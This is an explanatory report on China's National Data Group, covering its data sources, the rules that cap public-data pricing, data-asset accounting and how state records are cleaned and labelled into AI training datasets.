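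Agencies can more easily justify refusing to share data when liability is unclear. In *公共数据资源授权运营的模式选择、权益平衡与风险治理*, a study of models of authorised operation, 陈, 周 and 董 (2026) called for clearer boundaries of responsibility between the parties. They also saw unresolved conflicts between public benefit and profit, and between wide access and monopoly. If an agency's register wrongly lists a company as insolvent, an operator puts the entry into a product, and a bank then refuses the company a loan, the agency, the operator, the developer and the bank could each blame another. The NDA's registration guidelines cover false applications and mistakes by the registration body, but they do not settle who pays for an error in the data itself. That has to be settled in the contracts, and a cautious agency might prefer not to sign one.

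### What the shareholders hold

The group's phone and power shareholders have data that no city government could match. The academic Sun Yi told People's Daily that the phone companies hold communications data on more than a billion users, while the two grid companies have live records of how the country generates, distributes and consumes electricity. Sun called this a rare "rich seam" because the data is plentiful and already well structured. Power records could help forecast demand or spot failing equipment. Phone records are more sensitive because many describe identifiable people, whom privacy law protects.

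The shareholders do not have to give the group any of this data, because the group is a separate company. China Mobile's 15 per cent stake gives it a claim on the group, but gives the group no claim on China Mobile. The phone companies and grids keep whatever rights they have in their records until they agree to license or transfer them. The registration guidelines strengthen the grids' position by generally allowing water, gas, heating, power and public transport companies to register rights in the data their services produce, unless other rules provide otherwise. A grid company can therefore hold a certificate for records that a government department could not register.

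Companies also have financial reasons to keep their data. Since January 2024, China's accounting rules have let them record data as an asset. By December 2025, 136 companies listed on mainland stock markets had recorded 3.8 billion yuan of data on their balance sheets, according to USCC, and some of the largest entries belonged to the big telecoms companies. The total is only about an eighth of the group's registered capital, but the rules value data at what it cost to create, which may be far below what a buyer would pay. The telecoms operators also run their networks through listed subsidiaries, whose outside investors could fairly object if the parent gave valuable records to a related company for nothing.

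SASAC owns the phone and grid companies as well as a share of the group, so it could press them to cooperate. The clearest offer so far is China Southern Power Grid's plan to connect its energy data-sharing system to the group. The system is a "trusted data space", where parties use one another's data under enforced rules. The records would stay in this system, which the power industry controls, and users would access them there on the grid company's terms. That may be enough for the group to offer a forecasting service, but not to build an independent stock of training data.

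The first official pilots of trusted data spaces began in 2025, and by 22 November 2026 they had helped to produce 457 high-quality datasets and 136 industry-specific AI models, 刘 and 盛 reported in *我国首批可信数据空间创新发展试点取得阶段性进展* (2026). The pilots covered 13 cities, 22 industries and 28 companies. Shen Ke, chief data officer of Shanghai Data Group, said that suppliers in the city's data space can see who used their data, for what purpose and how. This addresses one common fear about sharing data. However, the pilots began before the National Data Group existed, and the figures do not include how many of the datasets outsiders can use.

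Data from private companies is harder to obtain. Stokols found that they had been slow to use official data exchanges because they saw little benefit, worried about giving away trade secrets and feared drawing the attention of regulators. An executive at a Shanghai data analytics firm told Stokols that two companies can simply sign a contract instead. The group will have to offer such firms something that a direct sale does not, and its state ownership may increase their fear of regulators.

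### The promise of six billion records

On 29 August 2026, 14 state companies launched what they called China's first "data opening month" at a data industry fair in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou. They promised free access to more than 500 data resources from over ten industries, including power, oil and gas pipelines, logistics, cars and farm machinery. The resources were expected to total more than 6 billion records, according to *覆盖电力、物流等行业 14家央国企将开放超60亿条高价值数据* (2026), 东方财富网's repost of a state television report.

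The total of six billion records is hard to interpret because one record can be anything from a single meter reading to a detailed engineering report. The Tianjin transport survey alone covered over 130 times as many records. The total matters far less than what the 14 companies chose to include, and companies will probably choose data that they don't mind others seeing.

China Southern Power Grid's part of the offer was the most specific. The company opened more than 100 kinds of data, including data on grid operation, equipment and the use of renewable power, for anyone to try free before discussing a deal. Xuan Liang, a deputy head of its digital department, suggested that research institutes could use regional electricity consumption to judge the health of an industry, and that power stations could plan their output from demand forecasts. Both are sensible uses of summary data, but neither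 involves training a general AI model. The company can also still charge for the data or refuse to supply it after the trial.

The companies made the pledge to the public seven weeks before the group's launch, so the group can use it like anyone else. It could also turn short trials into long-term supply, for example by negotiating standard licences with all 14 companies so that an AI developer needn't approach each one separately.

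### When the records themselves are poor

Zheng Lei, who runs a digital governance laboratory at Fudan University, told People's Daily that public data in China is often hard to use even after an agency opens it. Some of it is not good enough, and the rules for accessing it are incomplete. Formats are also inconsistent, as the provincial data company in central China found. The group can fix some of these problems when it cleans and labels the data, but it can't recover information that agencies never recorded.

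The registries offer buyers limited help in judging data quality. A registration body checks whether the applicant has described the data accurately and obtained it lawfully, and the applicant supplies a sample. The guidelines encourage these bodies to coordinate with firms that assess quality, but don't require an assessment for registration. A hospital dataset could therefore have a valid certificate and still be missing too many diagnoses to train a model. The group would do well to ask for trials like China Southern Power Grid's before it commits money to a source, particularly for old administrative records that were never expected to be read by outsiders.

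## How the group can charge for data and pay its way

When the group sells products made from public data, officials will limit what it can charge. The pricing rules are in *关于建立公共数据资源授权运营价格形成机制的通知* (2025), which the National Development and Reform Commission and the NDA issued in January and which took effect in March. The rules cover authorised operation, so they will apply to the group wherever a public body appoints it as operator. The group can generally negotiate resale prices for data it buys or licenses from companies.

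### Who pays for public data

Operators must supply products for public administration and public-interest causes free of charge. They may charge a service fee for products that industry uses. Officials set the maximum fee, a form of what Chinese law calls government-guided prices.

The rules have no separate category for AI training. A company training a commercial model would presumably pay, while a city using the same traffic records to plan bus routes would not. A public hospital developing a diagnostic model with a private partner is harder to classify, and the body that authorised the operator would probably have to decide whether the hospital pays.

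Officials and the operator set fees in three steps. First, planning and data officials calculate the maximum total the operator may earn from industry. The authorising body, such as a ministry or city government, then uses this total to set a maximum price for each product. Finally, the operator sets its prices, which can depend on the number of products, queries or months of use. An operator that has not completed a full year of business instead sets trial fees with guidance from the authorising body, and the group would start with these.

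The formula for the total is short:

- Maximum permitted revenue = operating cost + (operating cost × permitted profit rate) + tax
- Permitted profit rate = average yield on ten-year government bonds in the year before officials survey the costs + at most 6 percentage points

Operating cost means reasonable spending on products for industry, minus any government subsidy. It includes the operator's spending on computer platforms, data storage and cleaning, staff, overheads and obtaining the data.

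### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the group spends 110 million yuan in a year turning a ministry's records into products for industry and receives a subsidy of 10 million yuan, leaving an operating cost of 100 million yuan. If government bonds yielded 2 per cent on average and officials allow the full 6 points on top, the permitted profit rate is 8 per cent, or 8 million yuan. With 5 million yuan of tax, the group may earn at most 113 million yuan.

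The ministry might then cap the price of a query about a company's records at 1 yuan, expecting 60 million queries, and the price of a year's licence to a dataset at 1 million yuan, expecting 53 buyers. Together, these sales would bring in 113 million yuan.

If business goes better than expected and the group earns 125 million yuan, it exceeds the limit by 12 million, or nearly 11 per cent. The ministry must adjust the maximum prices when revenue differs from the limit by more than 10 per cent, but for smaller gaps it only guides the operator in changing its own prices. Officials also deduct the excess from what the operator may earn in the next review period, and can spread a large deduction over several periods. Reviews normally take place at least every three years.

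If the group earns only 80 million yuan, it loses at least 20 million. The ministry could raise the maximum prices, but that would not help much if the group had too few buyers. The rules provide no payment to make up for lost sales, so the operator bears its losses even though it gives back unexpected gains.

### What the formula rewards

State television explained the group's business with the example of a city's traffic data. A navigation app could use the data to predict congestion, a carmaker could train a driving system on it, and a shopping centre could use it to choose a site. According to 第一财经's account of the report, using one dataset many times multiplies its value.

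Under the pricing rules, most of that extra value would go to the buyers. The price limit depends on the group's costs, and a second copy of a dataset adds very little to them. If 106 firms in the example wanted the licence instead of 53, and costs stayed the same, the ministry would have to cut the price to about 500,000 yuan. That would be good for AI developers. It also fits a group manager's wish, quoted in People's Daily, to work with the shareholders to lower the cost of circulating data. 黄 and 马 (2026), in *新央企成立，有何深意*, likewise expect users to save money when the group prepares data once for many companies.

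A drawback is that higher costs allow higher profits. An operator that got officials to accept costs of 200 million yuan instead of 100 million could earn 16 million in profit instead of 8 million, if buyers would pay. The rules address this with cost surveys, separate accounts for public data and a yearly report from the authorising body. But officials will find it hard to judge what cleaning thirty years of hospital records should cost, especially if only one company has done it.

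The free products also cost the operator money. Operating cost in the formula covers only work for industry, so an operator cannot add the cost of serving government departments to the fees that companies pay. It needs a subsidy or must use its own funds. The group's first partners are provincial governments, so serving government departments could be a large part of its early work.

### What the group has said it will sell

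The group has named several lines of business but has published no prices for them. The table gives the position in late November 2026.

| Possible income | What the group has announced | Who would set the price |
|---|---|---|
| Products from public data | A priority for its work with provinces | Officials set the maximum |
| Data governance for industries | A service it will offer | The group and its client, by contract |
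| Datasets and corpora for AI | A service it will offer | Officials, if the data comes from authorised operation; otherwise by contract |
| Building and running data infrastructure | A priority for its work with provinces | Unclear |
| Products from shareholders' data | A general hope of working together | Probably by contract |

The group described its service lines to Xinhua at the launch, and a manager described the provincial priorities to state television a month later. The group has not announced any AI application software for sale, although 钛媒体 reported a registered scope that would allow it.

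Data governance work is probably the group's quickest way to earn money, because the client pays whether or not anyone later buys the resulting data. But a contractor normally gains no rights in its client's data, so this work leaves the group with little to sell to AI developers.

Power data could be more profitable because a commercial licence would probably be exempt from the limit on public data. But if a utility puts its data into authorised operation, its sector regulator becomes the authorising body and the same pricing rules apply. The two grid companies and the group may therefore prefer a commercial licence, while users who want cheap power data may prefer authorised operation.

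The agreements behind the Hebei and Ningxia pilots, signed on 18 and 20 November 2026, add no figures. 第一财经 listed authorised operation and infrastructure among the fields of cooperation in Hebei. In Ningxia the parties will start each project only when it is ready, according to 新京报's *3天内，新央企与2个省级政府签约* (2026), so any income is likely to arrive project by project. State television had said at the launch that the group would explore business models with others, which suggests it had not settled on one.

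### A trillion-yuan industry, loosely defined

China's data industry reached 6.78 trillion yuan (about a trillion US dollars) in 2025, up 15.7 per cent on the year before, according to China Daily's *New group will help boost unified data market* (2026). Accounts of the launch often give this figure as the size of the group's market. 黄 and 马 wrote that the country had 482,000 data companies by the end of 2025.

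The figure covers far more than data sales. The government's definition, in *关于促进数据产业高质量发展的指导意见* (2024), includes collection, storage, computing, trading, security and building infrastructure, so a company that stores other people's files on its servers can count towards the total without selling a dataset. The same document set a target of more than 15 per cent average annual growth to 2029, and growth in 2025 just met that rate.

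The estimate USCC cited, somewhat more than 200 billion yuan a year, is a better guide to the market for data itself. That is about 3 per cent of the larger figure, and companies make most of these trades directly with one another. The group would have to persuade some of them to trade through it, or find buyers for data that nobody sells yet.

### Data on the balance sheet

Chinese companies can also improve their accounts with data they have not sold. Accounting rules in force since January 2024 treat data that a company will use itself or license to others as an intangible asset, like a patent, and data that it plans to sell outright as inventory. Both are valued at cost. According to USCC, international and American standards treat the cost of creating data internally as an immediate expense, so the data never appears as an asset.

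Take a company with 100 million yuan in cash, no other assets and debts of 60 million, again with invented figures. It spends 10 million yuan cleaning its records. Ignoring tax, its accounts at the end of the year depend on how it treats the spending:

| Treatment of the 10 million yuan | Cash | Data asset | Total assets | Debt as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an expense | 90 million | 0 | 90 million | 67% |
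| As an asset | 90 million | 10 million | 100 million | 60% |

The company has the same cash and debts either way. The second treatment also keeps the 10 million yuan out of that year's losses, although the company must normally charge it against profit later as the data ages or sells. If nobody wants the data, the company will eventually have to write it off.

By the end of 2025, 136 listed companies had booked 3.8 billion yuan of data as assets, 75 per cent more than a year earlier, though 第一财经 found few science and technology firms among them. Beijing had 27 of the companies, more than anywhere else, according to *数据资产全过程管理试点收官年观察* (王 and 田, 2026). USCC counted another 417 unlisted companies by March 2026, over 300 of them local state enterprises, and pointed out that such firms had a clear incentive to make their debts look smaller relative to their assets.

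The group could use the same rules, which may make its early accounts look healthier. If it spends heavily on datasets that it has the right to sell or license, much of the cost could appear as an asset instead of a loss. Cash from customers will therefore be a more reliable measure of demand for its work than the size of its balance sheet.

### The halt to data-backed securities

Once data had a recorded value, companies began to raise money against it. A few took bank loans with data as collateral. Others issued asset-backed securities, which give investors a claim on future payments. For instance, a firm with regular subscribers to a weather dataset could raise money immediately by promising investors the next five years of subscription revenue.

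Data-backed issues grew fast. USCC put them at 5 billion yuan in 2025 and 20 billion in total by May 2026. For most of them, however, the money to repay investors came from business other than data. The first issue to rely entirely on income from data came only in May 2026. It raised 532 million yuan, and a state-owned financial company guaranteed it in case the data earned too little.

Regulators stepped in the next month. On 5 June 2026, 财新网's *独家｜数据资产ABS被暂停 城投套利融资受质疑* (2026) reported a suspension of securities backed by data assets. The stock exchanges had tried in April to hold down the number of applications, with little success among local government financing vehicles. These companies borrow for roads, public services and other local projects outside the official budget. Beijing has been trying to rein in this "hidden debt", which the International Monetary Fund estimated at 41 per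 cent of China's GDP in 2024. Financing vehicles were using data to get round the limits on borrowing, and investors relied on guarantees or unrelated payments for repayment.

Accounts differ on how complete the halt was. USCC wrote that China had stopped approving new issues, while 每日经济新闻's *数据资产ABS申报收紧 严防城投变相“假融资* (2026) described informal guidance that slowed applications and sales. People in the industry told the Chinese press that regulators were correcting a misuse and had not rejected the idea. They said it mattered whether the data produced real, stable income that others could verify.

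National Data Group needs this market less than local companies do, since it has large state shareholders and has been promised 30 billion yuan. But the episode is a warning about its wider business, because the owners of local datasets would have needed outside guarantees less if many of those datasets had been earning steady fees.

### Who can afford to wait

Professor Wang Chunhui told Southern Metropolis Daily that the group does not put short-term profit first. He was speaking as an outsider, and the company has made no such promise about its finances. His claim is still plausible, because the pricing rules would limit the group's profit on public data even if it sought more.

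Local data companies also have public duties, and People's Daily Online reported that many were short of cash and under pressure to make a profit. The report included no accounts or number of companies, so it is hard to tell how serious the shortages are. But they suggest that public data can be expensive to prepare long before it earns much. The group has more capital than any of these companies and can spread its costs over more buyers, so it should be able to wait longer for revenue.

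The group may still have to wait a long time for a normal return. To earn 5 per cent a year on 30 billion yuan, it would need an annual profit of 1.5 billion yuan. At the hypothetical 8 per cent rate used above, earning that from public data alone would require 18.75 billion yuan of approved costs a year and enough buyers to cover them. The group will almost certainly also need income from company data and services, or owners who accept a low return.

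Those owners would bear any losses first, in proportion to their stakes. A loss of 1 billion yuan, for example, would cost SASAC 200 million and the telecom and grid companies 700 million between them. Their holdings would lose value, but they would not have to pay in more than the capital they have promised. If the group lost all of that capital, its lenders and suppliers would go unpaid unless the state chose to rescue it. Lenders would probably expect a rescue for a central enterprise of this rank, so they might charge it less interest than its sales alone would justify.

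## How records become datasets for AI

By 21 November 2026 the group had not announced the release of any of the high-quality datasets and corpora it promised AI developers. Neither Xinhua's *China establishes data-focused new central SOE to unlock data value* (2026) nor Xinhua's Chinese report on the launch gives a subject, size or date for the first dataset. The Chinese report adds that the datasets should make AI development faster and better. 新京报 described the agreement with Hebei as involving data products "rooted in Xiong'an" that the partners still have to create.

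The government's AI Plus policy largely determines which datasets the group needs to make. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) describes the policy as weaving AI into the industrial fabric of the economy. A general chatbot can learn most of what it needs from the web, but a system that helps run a power grid or read hospital scans needs records that only grid operators and hospitals have. On 8 June 2026 the NDA issued a plan for supplying such datasets industry by industry. The state television report *事关数据赋能人工智能发展 国家层面首次系统部署* (2026) called it the first systematic national plan for using data to advance AI.

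第一财经's *国家数据局：到2028年底 建成一批覆盖重点领域、经过应用验证的行业高质量数据集* (2026) reports that the plan's target is to have datasets proven in use in key fields by the end of 2028. In the April draft, which CSET translated, the NDA asked only for "a number of" them. The target is vague about quantity but requires that someone has used the data.

The draft also gives the official definition of a high-quality industry dataset: a collection of processed data that developers can use directly to build and train AI models, and that improves the resulting applications. Most government files cannot be used directly this way, because the officials who wrote them were not thinking about training models.

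### What a developer needs the records for

AI companies used to ask whether any data existed, but now ask for enough good data suited to the task, NDA officials said at a meeting in Xiamen in November 2026 (邱, 2026, *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设*). The officials divided the work of building a dataset into defining the need, preparing the data, having experts label it and testing its quality. The need comes first because one set of records can serve several purposes, each requiring different preparation.

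In an invented example, a power grid operator keeps a fault log. When lightning, a falling branch or worn insulation makes a line trip, the log records the time, the line, the voltage and current readings, the weather and a repair crew's note on the cause. A developer wants a model that suggests the likely cause within seconds, so that dispatchers can send the right crew. The table lists four ways to use data in building and running such a model.

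| Use | What the data does | In the grid example | Other state records that suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Gives a new model broad knowledge, from a huge amount of material | Manuals, technical standards, years of sensor readings | Laws, official reports, scientific papers, weather archives |
| Fine-tuning | Teaches an existing model a particular task, from worked examples | Readings paired with the cause an engineer confirmed | Hospital scans with diagnoses, inspection reports |
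| Evaluation | Tests a model on cases it has not seen | Recent faults kept out of training | Small sets of any of these, with answers that experts have checked |
| Use while running | Gives a finished model the facts of the case in hand | Live readings, today's weather, the line's repair history | Business registers, traffic feeds, current regulations |

Fault logs would add little to the pretraining of a language model, because they are repetitive and contain few words. They are much better suited to fine-tuning and evaluation, where a few thousand cases with confirmed causes can be more useful than a far larger number of unexplained readings. The same is true of many administrative records.

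How clean the data has to be also depends on the stage of training. 李哲洙 and 李洪金, who work at a Beijing data company, argue in *面向大模型训练的数据集质量评估模型与方法研究* (2024) that pretraining data, fine-tuning data and data for aligning a model with chosen values each need their own quality measures. A few garbled pages among billions do little harm in pretraining, but a model fine-tuned on 2,000 examples learns directly from any wrong diagnosis among them.

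Demand for data is also shifting towards inference, which means running a finished model. The national data survey for 2025 found that data used for inference exceeded data used for training for the first time, according to 黄 and 马. The NDA runs the survey under rules approved by the National Bureau of Statistics, *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), which cite a legal duty on organisations to answer truthfully and completely. The result therefore deserves more weight than an industry estimate, although respondents may well distinguish training from inference in different ways. For the group, this means that a reliable live feed from a business register might sell better than a yearly copy.

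Pretraining text is a more crowded field, because other state bodies are already making corpora. On 17 July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' national science library, which had worked with almost a hundred research bodies, unveiled the Aocang S&T Corpus, which is meant to cover every major scientific discipline. The corpus is named after the largest state granary of the Qin dynasty, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). Before the group was founded, 李, 冯 and 黄 (2025) argued in *突破人工智能大模型的"数据瓶颈"* that China's corpora were too small and too low in quality for its AI developers, and proposed a national platform to run them. The group could take on that role, but it would have to offer something that the science library does not.

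### Choosing and cleaning the records

Someone has to decide which faults go into the dataset. If the grid company supplies only those serious enough for a formal report, the model won't be trained on minor ones and may classify a brief flicker as an emergency. If every record comes from the stormy south, the model may attribute too many faults to lightning in the dry north-west. These errors are easy to miss because the model scores well on test cases from the same region and fails only after someone installs it elsewhere. The group may have an advantage here because its two grid shareholders together cover nearly the whole country.

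Some causes of failure are too rare to supply enough examples. In the draft plan, the NDA encourages developers to fill such gaps with data from simulations or other models. For instance, an engineer could simulate a thousand failures of a new type of cable. But the simulated current readings will be less noisy than real ones, so a model trained mainly on them may miss the same failure in real data.

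Choosing which text to include is also a political decision. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, a curated collection intended to improve models' Chinese while keeping out ideologically suspect material. A model trained on such a corpus may write better Chinese but give thin or one-sided answers about events the curators left out. This filtering would matter for any general corpus the group sells, but it hardly matters for fault logs.

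The team next removes duplicates. The substation and the control centre may both log the same fault, with slightly different times and wording. If both copies stay in the training data, that fault counts twice in training. If one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the test overstates the model's accuracy, which is a worse problem. For example, if 200 of 1,000 test faults also appear in the training data, the model might get all 200 right from memory and 70 per cent of the other 800. It would then score 76 per cent, although its accuracy on new faults is only 70 per cent.

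MinHash is a common way to find near-copies of long documents. It gives each document a short numerical fingerprint so that a computer can quickly estimate how much two texts overlap. *训练数据的采集与清洗*, a textbook chapter from Tsinghua University Press, recommends MinHash and also recommends counting garbled and special characters to measure noise. Fault logs need a different test, such as checking whether two entries name the same line and have times within a few seconds of each other. The team must also avoid deleting real repeats, because it is useful for engineers to know that a line tripped three times in a minute.

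Some errors in the records look normal. A clock running five minutes slow can make a power line appear to trip before the storm arrives, and the model then learns to rule out lightning. One station may record current in amperes and another in kiloamperes, so that the same fault looks a thousand times bigger in one record than in the other. Robot developers also worry about timing. One entry in *高质量数据集需求清单*, a list of wanted datasets on the website of Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, requires the clocks of different sensors to agree to within 16 milliseconds.

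The NDA wants to solve such problems by having each system attach a standard description of what its data means, so that software can translate between systems. A field in one province's log and a differently named field in another's would both carry a tag meaning "current at the moment of the fault, in amperes". Liu Liehong, the head of the NDA, does not want to force everyone to store data in one format. He told a forum in Beijing in July 2026 that this would be extremely expensive and in many cases unrealistic, as reported in 每日经济新闻's *国家数据局局长刘烈宏：将加快出台高质量数据集格式要求、质量评测、数据标注等国家标准* (2026). Tagging is cheaper than rebuilding old systems, but someone who knows those systems still has to attach the right tags.

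The grid company has to remove personal details before the dataset leaves its control. The readings contain few, but a crew's note might include a householder's name and telephone number and mention that they depend on a breathing machine at home. A language model trained on such notes could repeat these details to a stranger. But deleting every location would make it impossible to match faults with local weather, which is one of the model's most useful inputs. Replacing an exact address with a district keeps most of the useful information, though the district may still identify one family in a village with only a few houses.

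### Labelling by people who know the answer

Labelling adds to each record the answer that the model should learn. The crew's note might read "cleared, restored 15:10", which shows when the power came back but not why it failed. An engineer has to study the readings or ask the crew before adding a label such as "cracked insulator". If the engineer guesses, the model learns to imitate the guesses, and testing it on the same engineer's labels will not reveal the problem.

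Buyers often require 99 per cent of labels to be correct. The Beijing bureau's list includes this requirement. A later list, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), applies it to a collection of videos for training robots and also requires faces and private areas to be masked. A dataset can meet this standard and still have serious errors in rare categories. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 faults with ten possible causes, the rarest of which accounts for only 50. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong and the mistakes fall evenly, about 11 other faults will be given the rare label. Nearly a fifth of the examples with that label will then be wrong, and a model trained on them will be unreliable on the rarest fault.

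The NDA wants more experts to label data. At the Xiamen meeting, its officials said that labelling was moving from simple tags to recording the process behind an answer. For the cracked insulator, an engineer would note that there was no storm and that the current rose in a particular pattern, which pointed to the insulator. A model trained on these steps is more likely to diagnose a fault that was not in its training data. The drawback is that the engineers who can write down these steps are also needed to keep the power on.

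Software can do some of the labeling. The draft plan lists three arrangements: a model labels and people correct it, people label and a model checks them, or a model labels and another model checks. The last is the cheapest and the riskiest. If both models were trained on the same flawed logs, they may give the same wrong cause, and nobody will notice the error until a crew arrives with the wrong equipment.

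By the end of June 2026, 140,000 people worked in data labelling in seven pilot cities in China (Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong), according to *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* (吴 and 刘, 2026). The cities had labelled more than 119 petabytes (119 million gigabytes) of data, or about 850 gigabytes per worker. That is more text than anyone could read, so most of the data is probably video, images and sensor data that software helped to label.

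In August the NDA announced pilots in 32 more cities, bringing the total to 39. They cover manufacturing, healthcare, transport and embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, according to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026). Four months earlier, in the draft plan, the NDA had cautioned regions against blindly following the trend and building duplicate low-level facilities. Expanding from seven cities to 39 makes such duplication harder to prevent. A city can recruit people to draw boxes around cars in a few weeks, but training specialists in grid faults takes far longer.

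### Documenting, testing and delivering

A dataset needs a written description of where the records came from, what each field means, which periods are missing and what the team changed. Without one, a developer might not know that the grid replaced its sensors in 2023. The model could then treat a difference between the old and new sensors as a difference between faults. A team short of time is likely to skimp on documentation because the work is dull and nobody notices when it is done well.

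Under the draft plan, testers check a dataset's quality by examining the data itself, for example by having a second engineer relabel a sample, and then measuring how a model performs after training on it. The NDA wants one evaluation to be valid nationwide, which would save sellers from repeating it for every buyer. But a test may be too easy. If it contains mostly lightning faults, a model can pass even if it performs poorly on insulation faults.

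The draft describes delivery as a progression from selling packages of data to selling live connections, then finished models and complete services. The fault dataset could start as a set of files and become a subscription with new faults every month. A developer who bought only the files would have a model that slowly went out of date as the grid gained new equipment. A subscriber could also report where the model went wrong, and engineers could label more of those cases. Chinese officials call this loop a "data flywheel".

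Developers also need to find the dataset. The NDA plans a national management platform that links catalogues while the files stay with their holders, an arrangement it calls "physically distributed and logically centralized". *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman 2026) ties the wider plan to the Chinese state's desire for social control and its national security aims as well as to AI. The two readings are compatible because developers and officials can use the same catalogue to find grid data.

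### What "AI-ready" means

The official test for a finished dataset has an English name, "AI-ready". According to USCC, it grades data on whether developers can technically use the data to train a model, whether the data needs little further preparation, and whether it measurably improves the model's performance. The NDA is promoting the standard as part of a campaign with 26 ministries to build datasets.

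The raw fault log would fail on the first two points because its notes are inconsistent and many causes are missing. After cleaning and labelling, it should pass both. A tester could check the third by training the same model with and without the new dataset, then testing both versions on faults that were not in their training data. If the new dataset raises the share of faults whose cause is correctly identified from 70 to 78 per cent, it passes the third point too.

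That result depends on the model as well as the data. A stronger model might already get 85 per cent right and gain nothing from the dataset. A dataset can therefore be AI-ready for one developer and useless to another, or pass the test this year and fail it next year with the same records. Three of the draft plan's other criteria, complete structure, varied content and accurate labels, are easier to assess because they describe the dataset itself. The fourth, suitability for models, also depends on the model.

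郑 and 杨 (2026), two researchers at Fudan University, take a broader view. They define technical readiness for public corpora as being easy to find, access, use, train on and trust, and they add separate public criteria, including openness and fair access. By their measure, an excellent fault dataset that the grid company sells to a single favoured partner would meet the technical criteria but not the public ones.

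The rules for grading datasets are still unfinished. In August 2025 six official research bodies published guidelines for building datasets under the NDA's direction, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A month later the state-run China Academy of Industrial Internet wrote in *工业高质量数据集研究报告* (2025) that the concept of a high-quality industrial dataset remained unclear and that standards for grading and classifying such datasets were incomplete. In July 2026 Liu was still promising to speed up national standards for formats, quality tests and labelling. The government's guide, *国家数据标准体系建设指南*, calls for a basically complete system of data standards, including standards for training datasets, by the end of 2026. Until then, the meaning of "high-quality" on a dataset's label may vary with the seller's province or industry.

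### How much China has

Official totals have grown quickly all the same:

| Date | High-quality datasets | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | No count given | Over 500 petabytes |
| End of 2025 | Over 100,000 | About 890 petabytes (calculated) |
| End of June 2026 | About 120,000 | Over 1,565 petabytes |
| August 2026 | Over 126,000 | No volume given |

The September figure comes from Liu, as quoted by USCC, and the August count comes from 黄 and 马. A headline listed in 每日经济新闻's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个* (2026) gives the count for the end of 2025 and puts the volume at about 310 times the digital holdings of the National Library of China. In June, the same comparison equated 1,565 petabytes with 547 times the library's holdings. If those holdings stayed the same size, the volume at the end of 2025 was about 890 petabytes.

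In the first half of 2026, the number of datasets rose by about a fifth, while their volume rose by about three-quarters. The average dataset grew from roughly 9 terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) to 13. The most likely reason is an increase in video and sensor recordings, which robot developers want and which take up a lot of space. The totals do not measure the datasets' accuracy or how many people used them.

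The high-quality datasets that existed in June 2026 were equal in volume to about 0.003 per cent of the 52.26 zettabytes (52.26 million petabytes) of data that China produced in 2025. This percentage is a poor measure of how much data goes to waste, because it compares a stock built up over several years with a single year's output. Much of that output is video and machine readings that nobody keeps or has any reason to keep, such as a night's footage of an empty road, which contains very little information.

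Volume is just as misleading when comparing datasets. If each fault record, including the engineer's diagnosis, takes up two kilobytes, a million of them fill two gigabytes, about as much as an hour of high-definition video. The records might represent decades of skilled work, but they would count for no more than the video in the national total.

Counts have a different weakness, because an agency can turn one dataset into ten by splitting it by year, or two agencies can each report the same one. Officials judged by the total have an incentive to inflate it in these ways, although no public evidence shows how common this is. A better measure would be how many developers trained on a dataset, paid for it and came back for the next version. The NDA seems to recognise the problem, since it told state television in July that its next steps included getting users to pay for datasets.

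Industrial data has the same problem on a larger scale. China has plenty of it, but poor coordination between firms, platforms and regions limits its use for training, according to *MIIT launches initiative to address data infrastructure bottlenecks*, an account of an industry ministry programme. Even when records are combined, the benefit may be unrelated to AI. Beijing's shared system for medical images means patients no longer have to carry films between hospitals, and Liu said it saved more than 150 million yuan in printing costs in 2025. The scans would still need checked diagnoses and the removal of patients' details before anyone could train a model on them.

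### A traffic system with an accuracy figure

One of the few official examples with a measured result comes from the transport ministry. It used a dataset on the operation of the road network to build an AI system that predicted where roads would be congested during the Spring Festival travel rush and recognised traffic incidents and bad weather in video. Gong Yongjun, a deputy head of the ministry's science and technology department, said the system was over 80 per cent accurate for congestion and over 92 per cent for video, Economic Information Daily reported in August 2026. The work predates the National Data Group, so a ministry can turn its own records into a working system without the group.

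The percentages are hard to judge because Gong did not say how the ministry tested the system, what counted as a correct answer or how well older methods did. Suppose the system made 1,000 forecasts and traffic jams occurred in 150 of those cases. A program that always predicted clear roads would be 85 per cent accurate but useless. A program that caught 120 of the jams and raised 170 false alarms would be only 80 per cent accurate, but traffic police would find it much more useful.

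Spring Festival traffic is also unusually predictable, since millions of people leave the same cities on the same few days each year. A forecast copied from the previous year's holiday might do quite well. To show how much the dataset contributed, the ministry would need to compare its system with that simple method and report missed jams separately from false alarms. The video figure needs the same comparison and error breakdown, preferably with separate results for fog, snow and darkness, when drivers most need the warning and cameras work worst.

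## The infrastructure for moving and using data

To use a finished dataset from another province, a developer must find it, get permission and bring it together with enough computing power. The group has promised to lead in connecting the systems that handle these steps. A commentary in Beijing Daily, published three days after the launch, compared the provincial data groups to regional power grids and the national group to the missing main grid. The comparison omits the main difficulty, which is that China's data systems have no common standard in general use, whereas regional grids can exchange power because they all run at 50 hertz.

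### The national plan

*Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025) sets out China's plan for this infrastructure. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the National Data Administration (NDA) and the industry ministry released it in January 2025, a month before the first reports of a national data company. The plan describes infrastructure built in layers, with security measures in each. Networks and computing centres are at the bottom. Above them are facilities for sharing data, such as trusted data spaces, then functions such as processing and trading, and finally applications in fields like healthcare and logistics.

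Companies, industries and regions build most of this for themselves. The state's main job is to make their systems work together through three common requirements:

- Catalogue identifiers, so that every dataset has a unique label that all systems recognise.
- Identity registration, so that a firm approved in one place can prove who it is in another.
- Interfaces, so that one system can send a request that another can read.

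The guidelines allow until the end of 2026 for trials and writing these standards. In 2027 and 2028, the agencies plan to connect systems on a large scale and reach most large and medium-sized cities. The main framework should be in place by 2029.

### One request, from search to payment

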